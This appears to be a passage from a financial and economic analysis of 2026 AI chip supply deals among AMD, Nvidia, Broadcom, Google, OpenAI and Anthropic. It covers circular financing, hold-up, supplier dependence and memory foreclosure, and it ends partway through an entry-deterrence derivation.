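AMD agreed in July 2026 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450 GPUs. Deployment starts in the first half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). AMD will also use Claude to develop its own software, so some of its money will reach Anthropic as ordinary revenue.

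AMD is buying shares in Anthropic for cash, which it did not do in its deal with OpenAI. Its risk is also easier to limit. If 2 gigawatts cost between $20 billion and $33 billion, in line with the estimates for Meta and OpenAI, the investment would cover 15 to 25 percent of the price, and Anthropic would have to find the rest elsewhere.

UA.News reports that part of AMD's funding depends on its equipment being put into operation. This gives Anthropic a reason to install the chips on time, but it also makes the investment somewhat like a rebate. An assessor should count only the minimum order and the minimum investment, if the contract sets any.

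Other suppliers have invested in Anthropic too. In November 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. When Anthropic went public a year later, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought shares in a separate $26 billion placement, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). AMD's purchase may count towards the $5 billion it had already promised, so adding the two could overstate its investment.

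### The charge of circular financing

Critics call AMD's warrants circular financing, and the same charge applies to loans and guarantees. A chip maker's rising revenue may attract more investors, who finance more purchases, and this can continue for years without enough revenue from AI users. Fortune (2026) called the Ohio project a test of whether AI can earn enough outside revenue to justify spending that the industry finances itself. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day in July when reports first put its guarantee at up to $250 billion.

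Circular financing can also spread losses. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Fortune that supplier guarantees may reduce the risk to individual lenders while concentrating it in the wider financial system. A bank that lends against Broadcom's guarantee depends less on Anthropic and more on Broadcom, as do many other lenders.

Huang denied that the Ohio deal was circular and said Nvidia was using its scale to secure sites that could hold several generations of chips. This is a reasonable defence of guaranteeing a building, because OpenAI still has to find money for the chips inside it, but it does not explain why Nvidia needed exclusive supply in return. The simplest explanation is that the guarantee is partly a way to win sales.

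A broader defence is that supplier credit is ordinary in industries with expensive equipment. Makers of cars, aircraft and farm machinery have lent to customers for decades. They know what used machines are worth and can often resell them. Chip makers have similar knowledge, and a developer with only a few years of revenue may have to pay more to borrow without their help. Danni Hewson of the investment platform AJ Bell argued that some circular financing was inevitable in a field with so few companies.

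The defence is sound but incomplete, because AI deals are more concentrated than most equipment finance. An aircraft maker can spread its loans across many airlines, and one airline can fail without reducing travel elsewhere. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed because customers would not pay enough for AI, other developers would probably cut their orders too. Used chips would then flood the market just as the guarantors had to sell them.

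### What happened to Lucent

Telecom equipment makers took similar risks around 2000. By September of that year Lucent, the largest American maker, had promised customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Many borrowers were young companies building networks for internet traffic that did not yet exist. When they ran out of money, Lucent lost the money it had lent them and their future orders. Its annual revenue fell by more than half within two years, though the wider collapse in telecom spending caused much of the drop.

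Supplier finance can distort orders, as Lucent's dealings with its customer Winstar show. In 1998 Lucent agreed to finance up to $2 billion of Winstar's network. Winstar repaid Lucent $188 million in December 2000 and filed for bankruptcy about four months later. In *In re Winstar Communications* (2009), a US appeals court upheld a ruling that Lucent must return the money. The courts found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment well before it was needed, which helped Lucent meet its revenue targets.

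The cap on Nvidia's Ohio guarantees is also about 25% of its annual revenue, estimated by annualizing its latest quarter. But Nvidia is much more profitable than Lucent was, and its guarantees start only as buildings open from 2028. Broadcom's support for Anthropic is much larger in proportion to Broadcom's AI chip sales, but Anthropic already has far more revenue than Lucent's startup customers did.

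Winstar's case suggests that an assessor should compare the delivery dates of financed chips with the dates when powered buildings will be ready for them. If a supplier books sales long before the customer can switch the chips on, it may be using the financing to bring orders forward and improve its results.

### Telling sound deals from unsound ones

The most important evidence is revenue from end users, excluding money from the developer's own suppliers. Anthropic does fairly well on this measure. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. No customer accounted for more than 10 percent of that, and the five largest accounted for about 25 percent, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Even if all five were also suppliers, about three quarters of its revenue would come from others. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude, so some of the money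 they pay Anthropic comes from independent users.

That revenue does not yet cover the payments due over the next year, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. The listing gives the company time to grow. Suppliers provided $26 billion of the $107.3 billion raised, so about three quarters came from the public offering. No chip maker guarantees those investors against losses, so their purchases are better evidence of confidence in Anthropic than the suppliers' purchases are.

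OpenAI is harder to judge because it publishes no comparable accounts. It has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Until it discloses its revenue and cash, an assessor cannot tell how likely it is that Nvidia will have to pay in Ohio.

The assets behind Nvidia's guarantee hold their resale value better than those behind Broadcom's. A building with land and a power connection can house several generations of chips, although few tenants could rent gigawatts at once. Accelerators age much faster. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that TPUs are also harder to lease again than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer users can run their software on them. An assessor should ask for resale estimates that assume a general fall in AI demand, because the developer is most likely to default then.

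A chip maker's ability to absorb a default depends on how its sales are spread across customers. About half of Nvidia's data-centre business comes from outside the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, according to Estrada's *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (2026). That spread offers less protection if some of the other customers also depend on Nvidia's credit. Huang expected as much as $600 billion of revenue from OpenAI alone by 2030. Broadcom expects Anthropic to become its largest compute customer in 2027. Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co described the financing as "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

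On this evidence, AMD's investment is the safest for the supplier, because AMD can lose at most $5 billion and Anthropic must get most of the purchase price from other sources. Broadcom has taken the largest risk relative to its AI sales, and its collateral loses value quickly, but its customer has substantial revenue and cash. Nvidia has better collateral and more profit to absorb a loss, but outsiders know too little about OpenAI's finances to call the Ohio guarantee sound.

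## Judging which side depends on the other

Loans and guarantees tie a chip maker to its customer, and the chips tie the customer to the chip maker. The side that would lose less if the deal ended has leverage to press for better prices, dates or other terms. How much each side would lose depends on its outside option (the best deal it could get elsewhere) and on how much it has spent on things useful only in this deal.

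### How hold-up works

Before signing a deal, a developer can compare several chip suppliers, and each supplier can look for other customers. Once a developer and a supplier have signed and begun to build, changing partner becomes expensive for both. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson called this shift from a competitive market to bargaining between two parties the "fundamental transformation". Economists call it hold-up when one party then uses the other's sunk investment to demand better terms.

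Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian worked out how much a party can lose this way in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). The limit is the difference between what an asset earns from its current user and what the next-best user would pay, which they called the "appropriable quasi-rent". If the current user took more than that, the owner would do better to leave.

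Suppose a supplier installs 100 megawatts of accelerators for a developer that agrees to pay $600 million a year. Running the machines costs $150 million a year, and buying them costs the equivalent of another $400 million a year. The next-best customer would pay $400 million a year, so once the machines are in place, the developer could demand a price just above that. The supplier would then lose money on the investment, but accepting would still be its best choice because it has already bought the machines. The appropriable amount is the difference between the agreed price and the next-best customer's price, or $200 million a year.

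The developer can be trapped in the same way. If moving its models to another chip would cost $300 million in engineering and lost time, the supplier could charge almost $300 million more than a competitor when the contract comes up for renewal.

A fixed price blocks both demands while the contract lasts. Hold-up is more likely at renewal, after a missed deadline, or when one side needs something the contract does not cover. Klein, Crawford and Alchian expected companies to solve severe cases by merging. Their best-known example was General Motors' 1926 purchase of the car-body maker Fisher Body, which they said had exploited a long-term contract. The economist Ronald Coase later disputed that Fisher had done so. The argument about hold-up does not depend on that case, but an assessor should not assume that a company will use its leverage whenever it can, because a supplier that exploits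 one developer may lose orders from the others.

### Software, buildings and custom chips

A developer's fastest code uses features specific to the chip it runs on, which makes switching chips harder. Common programming tools let a model run on several makes of accelerator, but engineers may need months of tuning before it runs as cheaply on a new one. Anthropic has already done much of this work. When it announced its TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom, it said it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. A developer that has used only Nvidia chips has a weaker alternative to Nvidia, even if another supplier offers it the same price.

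A data centre's land, building shell and power connection suit any accelerator, but its cooling pipes, power distribution and network cabling may fit only one rack design. Replacing them takes time and money, and the building's owner usually bears that risk unless the lease passes it to the AI developer. A contract, such as the one giving Nvidia exclusivity at the Ohio campus, can tie a site to one supplier more tightly than this equipment does.

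A chip designed for one customer makes the customer and the supplier depend on each other. In June 2026 OpenAI unveiled Jalapeno, an inference chip it developed with Broadcom. *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Broadcom has begun shipping it and is already developing OpenAI's third-generation chip. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, who was promoting his product, told investors that a developer with a chip fitted to its own models "will outperform any GPU". But the more closely the chips fit OpenAI's models, the less another buyer would pay for them if OpenAI cancelled. OpenAI also could not order the same chip from AMD or Nvidia if Broadcom were late. The contract should therefore settle who owns the design and whether OpenAI may take it to another company.

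### Four measurements

An assessor can judge dependence by taking four measurements in order.

1. **The supplier's share of the buyer's compute.** Use the capacity due over the next few years, and separate binding orders from plans. Count rented chips under their maker as well as under the cloud provider, because a developer that rents Nvidia chips from five clouds still depends on Nvidia.
2. **The buyer's share of the supplier's revenue.** Companies listed in the United States must disclose when one customer provides 10 percent or more of revenue, though they often withhold the name. The backlog of contracted revenue is a better guide to the future than last year's sales.
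3. **The time each side needs to switch.** The buyer has to find chips and a suitable building and adapt its software. The supplier has to find a customer that will pay a similar price.
4. **Control of scarce parts.** If the supplier holds the long-term contracts for wafers and memory, the buyer cannot replace it just by choosing another design. A buyer that has reserved memory itself can offer it to a different chip maker.

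The first three measurements give a rough estimate of what a complete break would cost:

buyer's loss = supplier's share of compute × months the buyer needs to switch

supplier's loss = buyer's share of revenue × months the supplier needs to switch.

If a developer loses a supplier that provides 40 percent of its compute and needs 15 months to replace it, the developer loses the equivalent of six months of its total compute. Contracts normally forbid such a break, so the result shows how strong each side's threat is when the contract ends or fails. The fourth measurement is a check on the switching times.

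### Commitments by supplier

The table below lists the main commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rows list chip makers and leave out clouds such as Microsoft and Oracle, which deliver many of the same chips. Most of Anthropic's rows list the company it pays. The Nvidia figure for OpenAI comes from *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026), and the terms of Anthropic's deal with Volta Infra, a data-centre company in Norway, come from Forkast.

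| Buyer | Supplier | Amount | Dates | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia | About 12 gigawatts | Through 2030 | Nvidia calls it a commitment; check the hardware contracts |
| OpenAI | AMD | Up to 6 gigawatts | From late 2026 | One gigawatt binding |
| OpenAI | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | Late 2026 to 2029 | Shipments under way; binding volume unknown |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | 750 megawatts, over $20 billion | Through 2028, running late | Take-or-pay if Cerebras meets conditions |
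| OpenAI | Google | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Reported plan to buy TPUs |
| Anthropic | Google | $111 billion of cloud services | Term not stated | Payable whatever the usage |
| Anthropic | Amazon | $110 billion of cloud services | Main agreement runs ten years from 2026 | Payable whatever the usage |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $31 billion of cloud services | Main commitment made in November 2025 | Payable whatever the usage |
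| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | First contract allows exit on 90 days' notice |
| Anthropic | Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Term not stated | Agreed, but the amount is a ceiling |
| Anthropic | Infrastructure partners, for TPUs | $125.2 billion of rent | Five years | Lease, with Broadcom's support |
| Anthropic | AMD | Up to 2 gigawatts | From early 2027 | Plan; binding minimum unknown |
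| Anthropic | Volta Infra | $10 billion, 133 megawatts | Six years | Reported agreement |

Downing puts Anthropic's TPU and GPU contracts at roughly $800 billion, based on the prospectus of October 2026. The dollar amounts in the table add up to about $594 billion, including some upper limits, so the table doesn't match about $200 billion of Downing's total to a supplier. The $900.9 billion in the November amendment also includes obligations unrelated to computing. thezvi also counts about $800 billion and expects Anthropic to need more.

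InterCapital lists another 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs from Google and Broadcom for 2027 to 2031. The table omits them because they may be the same capacity that Anthropic pays for through Google's cloud or its leases.

OpenAI has no comparable total. It is projected to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares that projection with an earlier estimate of $517 billion for Anthropic's deals. OpenAI can spend less than projected without anyone's consent, so the comparison does not show which developer is more tightly bound to its suppliers.

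Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX shows how much exit terms matter. It costs about $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, a total of nearly $45 billion, and Anthropic confirmed the figures to Techopedia. But either party may end it on 90 days' notice, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute*. So at any time, Anthropic is committed to paying only about $3.75 billion and is assured of only three months of compute. An assessor should check whether the later SpaceX agreements have the same exit right.

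### Cerebras and Nvidia compared

OpenAI's deals with Cerebras, a startup, and Nvidia, a large supplier, show how the measurements work. If OpenAI receives every gigawatt listed for it in the table, it will have 28.75 gigawatts, excluding TPUs. If AMD delivers only its binding gigawatt and the Broadcom chips fail, the total falls to 13.75 gigawatts. The shares below are calculated from both totals and are approximate because the delivery periods differ. The switching times are assumptions.

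| Measurement | Cerebras | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's compute | 3% to 5% | 42% to 87% |
| OpenAI's share of the supplier's revenue | More than half of contracted revenue | At most about a quarter |
| Months for OpenAI to switch | 12 | 18 |
| Months for the supplier to switch | 12 | 3 |
| OpenAI's loss, in months of compute | 0.3 to 0.7 | 7.5 to 15.7 |
| Supplier's loss, in months of revenue | More than 6 | At most about 0.8 |
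| Control of scarce parts | TSMC wafers secured, but terms unknown | Large long-term supplier contracts |

On these numbers Cerebras depends on OpenAI far more than OpenAI depends on Cerebras. OpenAI's loan to Cerebras adds to its leverage.

The shortage weakens that leverage for now. Zacks reported that Cerebras has charged more on recent business than OpenAI agreed to pay. If another customer would take OpenAI's capacity at a higher price, the appropriable quasi-rent is zero, and OpenAI gains little by threatening to leave. The contract's restrictions on sales to named competitors then matter more, since they may rule out the customers who would pay most. The small share also understates OpenAI's need for Cerebras, because its faster GPT-5.6 Sol service relies on speed that ordinary accelerators do not provide.

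Nvidia is in a much stronger position. Its revenue share in the table comes from its own forecast, reported by Duprey, that AI labs backed by its balance sheet will make up about a quarter of its business next year, and OpenAI is only one of those labs. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia could sell the chips meant for OpenAI to someone else within months. OpenAI also relies on Nvidia's credit. According to *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026), Altman said in November that people still trust Nvidia's guarantees. OpenAI would struggle to find another guarantor of that size.

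A slump would narrow the gap. If Nvidia needed 12 months to replace OpenAI's orders, its loss would rise to as much as three months of revenue. Nvidia would still owe its own suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars and might have to pay under the Ohio guarantee. OpenAI could then ask for lower prices or later deliveries, and Nvidia might agree in order to keep OpenAI solvent.

The custom chips change the comparison more than any other item. Nvidia would supply less than half of OpenAI's compute if Broadcom and AMD deliver every planned gigawatt, but close to nine tenths if most of that capacity is not delivered. Ehsan reports that Tan expected to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chip in 2027 and could foresee more than five gigawatts in 2028. If Broadcom meets those dates, OpenAI will have a credible alternative to Nvidia for inference but will depend more on Broadcom.

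Anthropic is moving further in that direction. 22V Research estimates that Nvidia's share of Anthropic's compute will peak in 2027 and that Broadcom's chips will account for more than 70 percent by the end of the decade. With an 18-month switching time, Anthropic would lose more than a year of compute in a break with Broadcom. Broadcom would also suffer, because it expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer, with OpenAI second. This mutual dependence makes hold-up less likely, although Broadcom has extra influence as Anthropic's lender. It also means that the failure of either company would seriously damage the other.

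### When the supplier is a competitor

An independent chip maker that loses a customer has to find another one, but Google can use the chips itself to train and run its Gemini models. It can make that switch almost immediately, which gives it an outside option that neither Broadcom nor AMD has. In a shortage, Google may also earn more by using compute to improve its own models than by selling it to a competitor.

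Anthropic depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. SpaceX also supplies Anthropic with compute and competes with it, since its AI business develops the Grok models. SpaceX's right to end its contract on 90 days' notice is therefore a larger risk than the same clause would be with a supplier that didn't compete with Anthropic.

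Suppliers that invest in a developer, however, have a reason to keep supplying it, because cutting its computing power would reduce the value of their own shares. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among Anthropic's backers. Amazon has invested $5 billion this year and may add up to $20 billion if Anthropic meets milestones, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The incentive to keep supplying is limited, because if Google cut Anthropic's supply, it would bear only part of Anthropic's loss and keep the whole benefit to Gemini.

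These shareholdings give the suppliers little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic partners mainly hold non-voting shares, and a company owned by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Any pressure from the suppliers would have to come through the compute they provide.

OpenAI already rents Google's chips and would depend on Google more if it carried out its reported plan to buy TPUs. TechRadar called the plan a pledge in its headline, *OpenAI pledges to buy Google AI chips*, but neither company has disclosed a binding order.

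Buying TPUs would protect OpenAI better than renting them. Google could decline to renew a rental, but it could not easily take back chips that OpenAI owned and kept in its own building. OpenAI would still need Google for software updates, spare parts and the next generation of chips. Even a small purchase could strengthen OpenAI's bargaining position with Nvidia, because OpenAI could switch faster if its code already ran on TPUs.

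A contract with a supplier that is also a competitor needs some terms that other supply contracts can omit. The assessor should look for a rule on how the supplier divides scarce capacity between its customers and its own teams, and for the date when customers get each new generation of chips. The supplier can also tell from orders when a developer plans to train a large model and how large it may be. The contract should therefore bar the supplier's sales and data-centre staff from passing that information to its model developers.

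### Altman's warning about the same few buyers

On 16 November 2026, in an interview at Semafor's Silicon Valley & the World event, Altman said that many chip makers expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. Duprey quotes him as saying that they approach the supply chain "assuming that we’re going to buy all of their chips". He still expected demand for computing to grow in the long run, but was concerned that supply and demand might not match over shorter periods.

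Altman had given the same warning on 31 October to about 50 heads of Samsung companies at a closed meeting in South Korea, according to Amprazis (2026), in *Sam Altman*. In a longer version of the November remark, in 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), he explains how the error could arise. For years the industry had essentially one supplier of AI chips. Companies planning wafer capacity could ask a developer such as OpenAI what it expected to need and get a fairly reliable answer. Now that there are several chip makers, each may present the same demand as its own.

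Suppose OpenAI will buy 10 gigawatts of chips in a year, and three chip makers each plan to supply 6. Together, the chip makers will ask foundries and memory makers for enough parts for 18 gigawatts. Each plan is reasonable by itself, but 8 gigawatts of chips will have no buyer.

Samsung replied on 18 November that it saw no bubble and that independent neoclouds made up only 8 percent of the market, Amprazis reports. That doesn't answer Altman's point, because the larger clouds also buy chips to serve OpenAI and Anthropic. Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, told investors that 2027 was almost fully booked, and Micron has also committed most of its output. Those full order books don't fully answer it either, because the orders come partly from chip makers and their customers and could count the same final demand more than once.

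Altman is an interested party, because a buyer improves its bargaining position by telling sellers that its demand is limited and that they have many competitors. Yet excess capacity would make chips cheaper for OpenAI, so a purely self-interested buyer might have encouraged suppliers to keep building. His account of how suppliers counted some demand twice is plausible, but he gave no figures for how much.

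If he is right, leverage will move from suppliers to buyers when the new capacity opens. Developers that kept their later orders optional could then get lower prices, while those with long take-or-pay contracts would have to renegotiate to get them. Anthropic appears to have more to lose from this shift than OpenAI, because its commitments stretch to 2045 while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Chip makers, unlike buyers, should prefer firm orders now to options later.

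### Whether more suppliers make a developer independent

Anthropic reasonably says that its mix of chips gives customers better performance and greater resilience. Forkast describes the mix as designed so that no single supply-chain failure can stop Anthropic from running its models, but it overlooks how many of the suppliers share the same foundry, packaging plants and memory makers.

A second chip supplier helps a developer if the first raises its prices, delivers late or designs a poor chip. The developer can move some work at once if its software already runs on both suppliers' chips. It may not be able to buy replacement chips, though, because the second supplier also needs wafers and memory. The strength of a threat to switch therefore depends on how much of each the second supplier has already secured.

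A simple calculation shows where diversification stops helping. Let *p* be the chance that a chip supplier fails to deliver in a given year, *q* the chance that the foundry they all use fails, and *n* the number of suppliers. If the suppliers' own failures are independent, the chance that the developer receives nothing is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*ⁿ.

With *p* at 10 percent and *q* at 5 percent, a developer with one supplier has a 14.5 percent chance of receiving nothing. With four suppliers, the chance falls to just over 5 percent. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the foundry they share, so a fifth supplier would barely reduce it. If the developer divides its order equally, the average share that fails to arrive is 14.5 percent with either one supplier or four. Diversification is still worthwhile because it makes total loss less likely, although it makes partial loss more likely.

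OpenAI's experience fits this pattern. According to Infobae's *Quiero que la gente tenga mucha RAM* (2026), Altman said at the Semafor event that memory, server assembly, data-centre capacity or a single component had held the company back at different times. Switching to another make of accelerator would have helped only if it needed less of whatever was scarce.

To judge whether a new supplier would make a developer more independent, an assessor should list the supplier's foundry, packaging plant, memory maker and data-centre sites beside those of the developer's existing suppliers. Buying from AMD or Google gives a developer more bargaining power against Nvidia but little protection from a disruption at TSMC. Buying from Cerebras reduces dependence on memory makers but not on TSMC.

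Samsung could make a larger difference to OpenAI. The two companies are working together on future chips, but Ehsan notes that OpenAI has not said whether Samsung will manufacture them, help to design them or only supply memory. Manufacturing at Samsung would give OpenAI a source of chips outside TSMC. If Samsung also supplied the memory, OpenAI would depend on one company for both manufacturing and memory, which are both scarce.

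## Testing whether a deal keeps chips from competitors

When a developer reserves memory or chips during a shortage, it may leave less for everyone else. Competition lawyers call it foreclosure when a deal denies competitors a supply they need or enough customers to stay in business. A large buyer's purchase commitments could tie up supply that other AI developers need, and critics accused OpenAI of doing this with memory in 2025. A large supplier could tie up customers that other chip makers need, for instance with long contracts that are expensive to leave.

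### How a buyer can raise its competitors' costs

A deal can hurt a competitor without harming competition. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, proposed a two-step test. An authority first asks whether the deal unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs. If so, it asks whether the buyer can now charge its customers more than a competitive price.

Many exclusive deals fail the first step of this test. If a developer agrees to buy all its memory from Samsung, other buyers lose access to that memory, but the developer also stops bidding for memory from SK Hynix and Micron. Supply and demand in the open market fall by the same amount, so the price may not change.

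Krattenmaker and Salop describe four situations in which costs do rise. The memory examples below are hypothetical.

| Their name for it | What happens | Example in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | The buyer ties up the cheapest suppliers | A developer reserves everything the most efficient memory maker can produce |
| Real foreclosure | The buyer withholds so much supply that competitors bid up the price of the rest | A developer reserves far more wafers than it will use |
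| Cartel ringmaster | The buyer gets suppliers to refuse its competitors or charge them more | A contract sets a minimum price for other developers |
| Frankenstein monster | So few suppliers remain that they can raise prices together | Other developers can buy from only one maker |

In the early twentieth century, the American aluminium company Alcoa got some power companies to promise not to supply other aluminium makers, apparently without buying any electricity from those power companies. This was real foreclosure, because the deal's only purpose was to exclude competitors. A buyer that uses everything it orders is much harder to criticise. In 1986, Krattenmaker and Salop knew of no court that had condemned a purchase simply because competitors could no longer buy the same units.

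They measure the lost supply with a net foreclosure rate. Let *T* be the capacity the deal ties up, *B* the capacity the buyer already used and *W* the total capacity. Then

net foreclosure rate = (*T* − *B*) ÷ (*W* − *B*).

If a buyer that used 10 percent of chip capacity ties up 30 percent, competitors lose 20 of the 90 percentage points that were open to them, or 22 percent of their supply. Multiplying that 22 percent by chips' share of competitors' costs gives a rough estimate of how much those costs rise. The estimate assumes that no new supply appears and that a 1 percent price rise reduces purchases by 1 percent.

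### OpenAI's memory letters

In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent in Seoul with Samsung and SK Hynix covering DRAM, the working memory of computers, and its stacked form, HBM. The memory was for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank. According to DIGITIMES, both makers confirmed that OpenAI might need up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* quotes a South Korean presidential adviser who said more cautiously that OpenAI was "seeking to order" them.

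Clubic's *OpenAI a signé des deals pour 40% de la RAM mondiale* gets its 40 percent by dividing the 900,000 wafers by an estimated world capacity of 2.25 million a month. This compares a future maximum with existing capacity. OpenAI said, in a statement reported in Capital Brief's *Samsung, SK Hynix agree to supply chips for OpenAI's Stargate*, that the makers planned to scale up production, "targeting" 900,000 wafers. Particle News' *OpenAI Signs LOIs With Samsung, SK on Memory Supply* dates the need for them to around 2029. If world capacity grew by 10 percent a year from 2025, 900,000 wafers would be about 27 percent of it by then.

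The net foreclosure rate depends heavily on new capacity. The table assumes that OpenAI already used 5 percent of the 2.25 million wafers and that memory makes up 20 percent of a competing developer's compute costs.

| Source of OpenAI's wafers | Net foreclosure rate | Rise in competitors' compute costs |
|---|---|---|
| All from existing capacity | 37% | 7.4% |
| Half from new capacity | 16% | 3.2% |
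| All from new capacity | None | None |

Krattenmaker and Salop suggest 5 percent as one possible threshold for concern, so on these assumptions the letters would matter only if the makers diverted most of the wafers from other customers. Some of the wafers may also duplicate orders from Nvidia and AMD, so an assessor could count the same memory twice. According to Korean reports in TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output*, much of the demand was expected to be for HBM, which Nvidia and AMD also buy for accelerators they sell to OpenAI.

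HBM needs a separate calculation because so few companies make it. Samsung and SK Hynix earned about 83 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM*. Authorities measure concentration by adding the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. With Micron as the third seller, the total is at least about 3,700, more than double the 1,800 that US merger guidelines treated as highly concentrated in 1986. If Samsung and SK Hynix sold only to OpenAI, other buyers would depend on Micron, and the total for them would be 10,000. However, the reported terms did not require either maker to stop selling to others, and SK Hynix has since signed agreements with 14 customers.

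### What OpenAI ordered and why prices rose

No firm order under the letters has become public, and Clubic reported in spring 2026 that OpenAI had never placed one. Altman met both groups again on 31 October, according to *Sam Altman meets with Samsung, SK as memory crunch deepens* (Wang, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Samsung still cited the letter of intent when describing the relationship. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* reported that neither group announced a supply agreement. But OpenAI may have bought memory privately or through chip makers.

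Memory prices rose after the letters. Clubic found that a 32-gigabyte memory kit at one French retailer went from €139 to more than €340 within weeks. Contract prices also surged, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*, and in December 2025 Micron closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand. The timing makes it plausible that the letters contributed to the price increases. Buyers who expected OpenAI to take 40 percent of output had reason to stock up, and sellers had reason to wait for higher prices.

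The letters cannot explain most of a shortage that has lasted a year. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had already moved production towards HBM and server memory, which earn more than memory for personal computers. TrendForce estimated that data centres would take 70 percent of all memory chips made in 2026. It put the year's DRAM shortfall at only 1 to 2 percent, so prices seem to respond strongly to small gaps between supply and demand. They also respond to expectations. In March 2026 Google published a way to reduce the memory AI models need while running. Samsung's shares fell 5 percent overnight and SK Hynix's fell 6 percent, and Clubic attributes the start of a price correction to the paper. Retail prices fell about 7 percent that month but were still four times their pre-shortage level.

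Clubic also says neither maker knew the other was signing a similar letter. That is unlikely, because the chairmen of both groups met Altman and South Korea's president together when they announced the plans.

Higher memory prices also hurt OpenAI, unless it had a price guarantee. The most important unknown is therefore whether the letters, or any later contract, fixed a price. If they did, OpenAI could have gained an advantage over developers that paid the market price. Without a fixed price or exclusivity, the letters look more like a disruptive demand forecast than foreclosure.

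### When buying too much is illegal

American courts make it hard to win a claim that a company bought too much. In *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc.*, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court and was decided in 2007, the sawmill Ross-Simmons blamed its closure on Weyerhaeuser, a larger competitor that had bid up the price of logs. Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65 percent of the region's alder logs, and logs could make up 75 percent of a sawmill's costs. The trial court told jurors they could find against Weyerhaeuser if it bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, to keep them from Ross-Simmons. The jury awarded $26 million, which the court tripled to about $79 million.

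The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that standard. A competitor must prove two things:

- the bidding pushed the buyer's cost of making its product above the revenue from selling it
- the buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering its losses later by using its power as a dominant buyer to push input prices down.

A case against OpenAI over memory would probably fail on the second point. Phone makers, computer makers and cloud companies would keep buying DRAM even if several AI developers closed, so OpenAI could hardly dictate its price. The Court also listed hedging against future shortages as a legitimate reason to buy extra.

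The ruling leaves a gap because the case involved no threat of greater concentration in the market for finished lumber. A developer might instead drive out competing developers and recover its losses by charging AI users more. Krattenmaker and Salop's second step addresses that danger, but their approach would make it easier for competitors to sue. In a reply, the law professor Wesley Liebeler described how the Supreme Court had spent the previous decade abandoning precedents that let companies recover damages for private injury alone. Judges worry that a looser test would discourage efficient companies from bidding for what they need.

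### How exit payments can keep out a cheaper chip

A supplier can also foreclose competitors through its contracts with customers. In 1987 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed why a buyer might agree to a contract that keeps out a cheaper supplier. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of university lecture notes, works through a simple version of their argument.

A buyer wants one unit and values it at 1. An established supplier can make it for 1/2. A possible entrant's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody knows it when the buyer and the established supplier negotiate.

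Without a contract, the entrant enters if its cost is below 1/2, which happens half the time. It wins the sale by charging just under 1/2, so the buyer gains about 1/2. If the entrant stays out, the established supplier charges 1 and the buyer gains nothing. On average, the buyer gains 1/4.

The established supplier can therefore offer a contract at a price of 3/4, because that guarantees the buyer the same gain of 1/4. The contract also sets damages, *d*, that the buyer must pay if it leaves. The buyer will switch only if the entrant's price plus the damages is no more than 3/4. The entrant can charge at most 3/4 − *d*, which is also the chance that its cost is low enough to enter. The established supplier earns *d* if the buyer leaves and 1/4 if it stays, so its expected profit is

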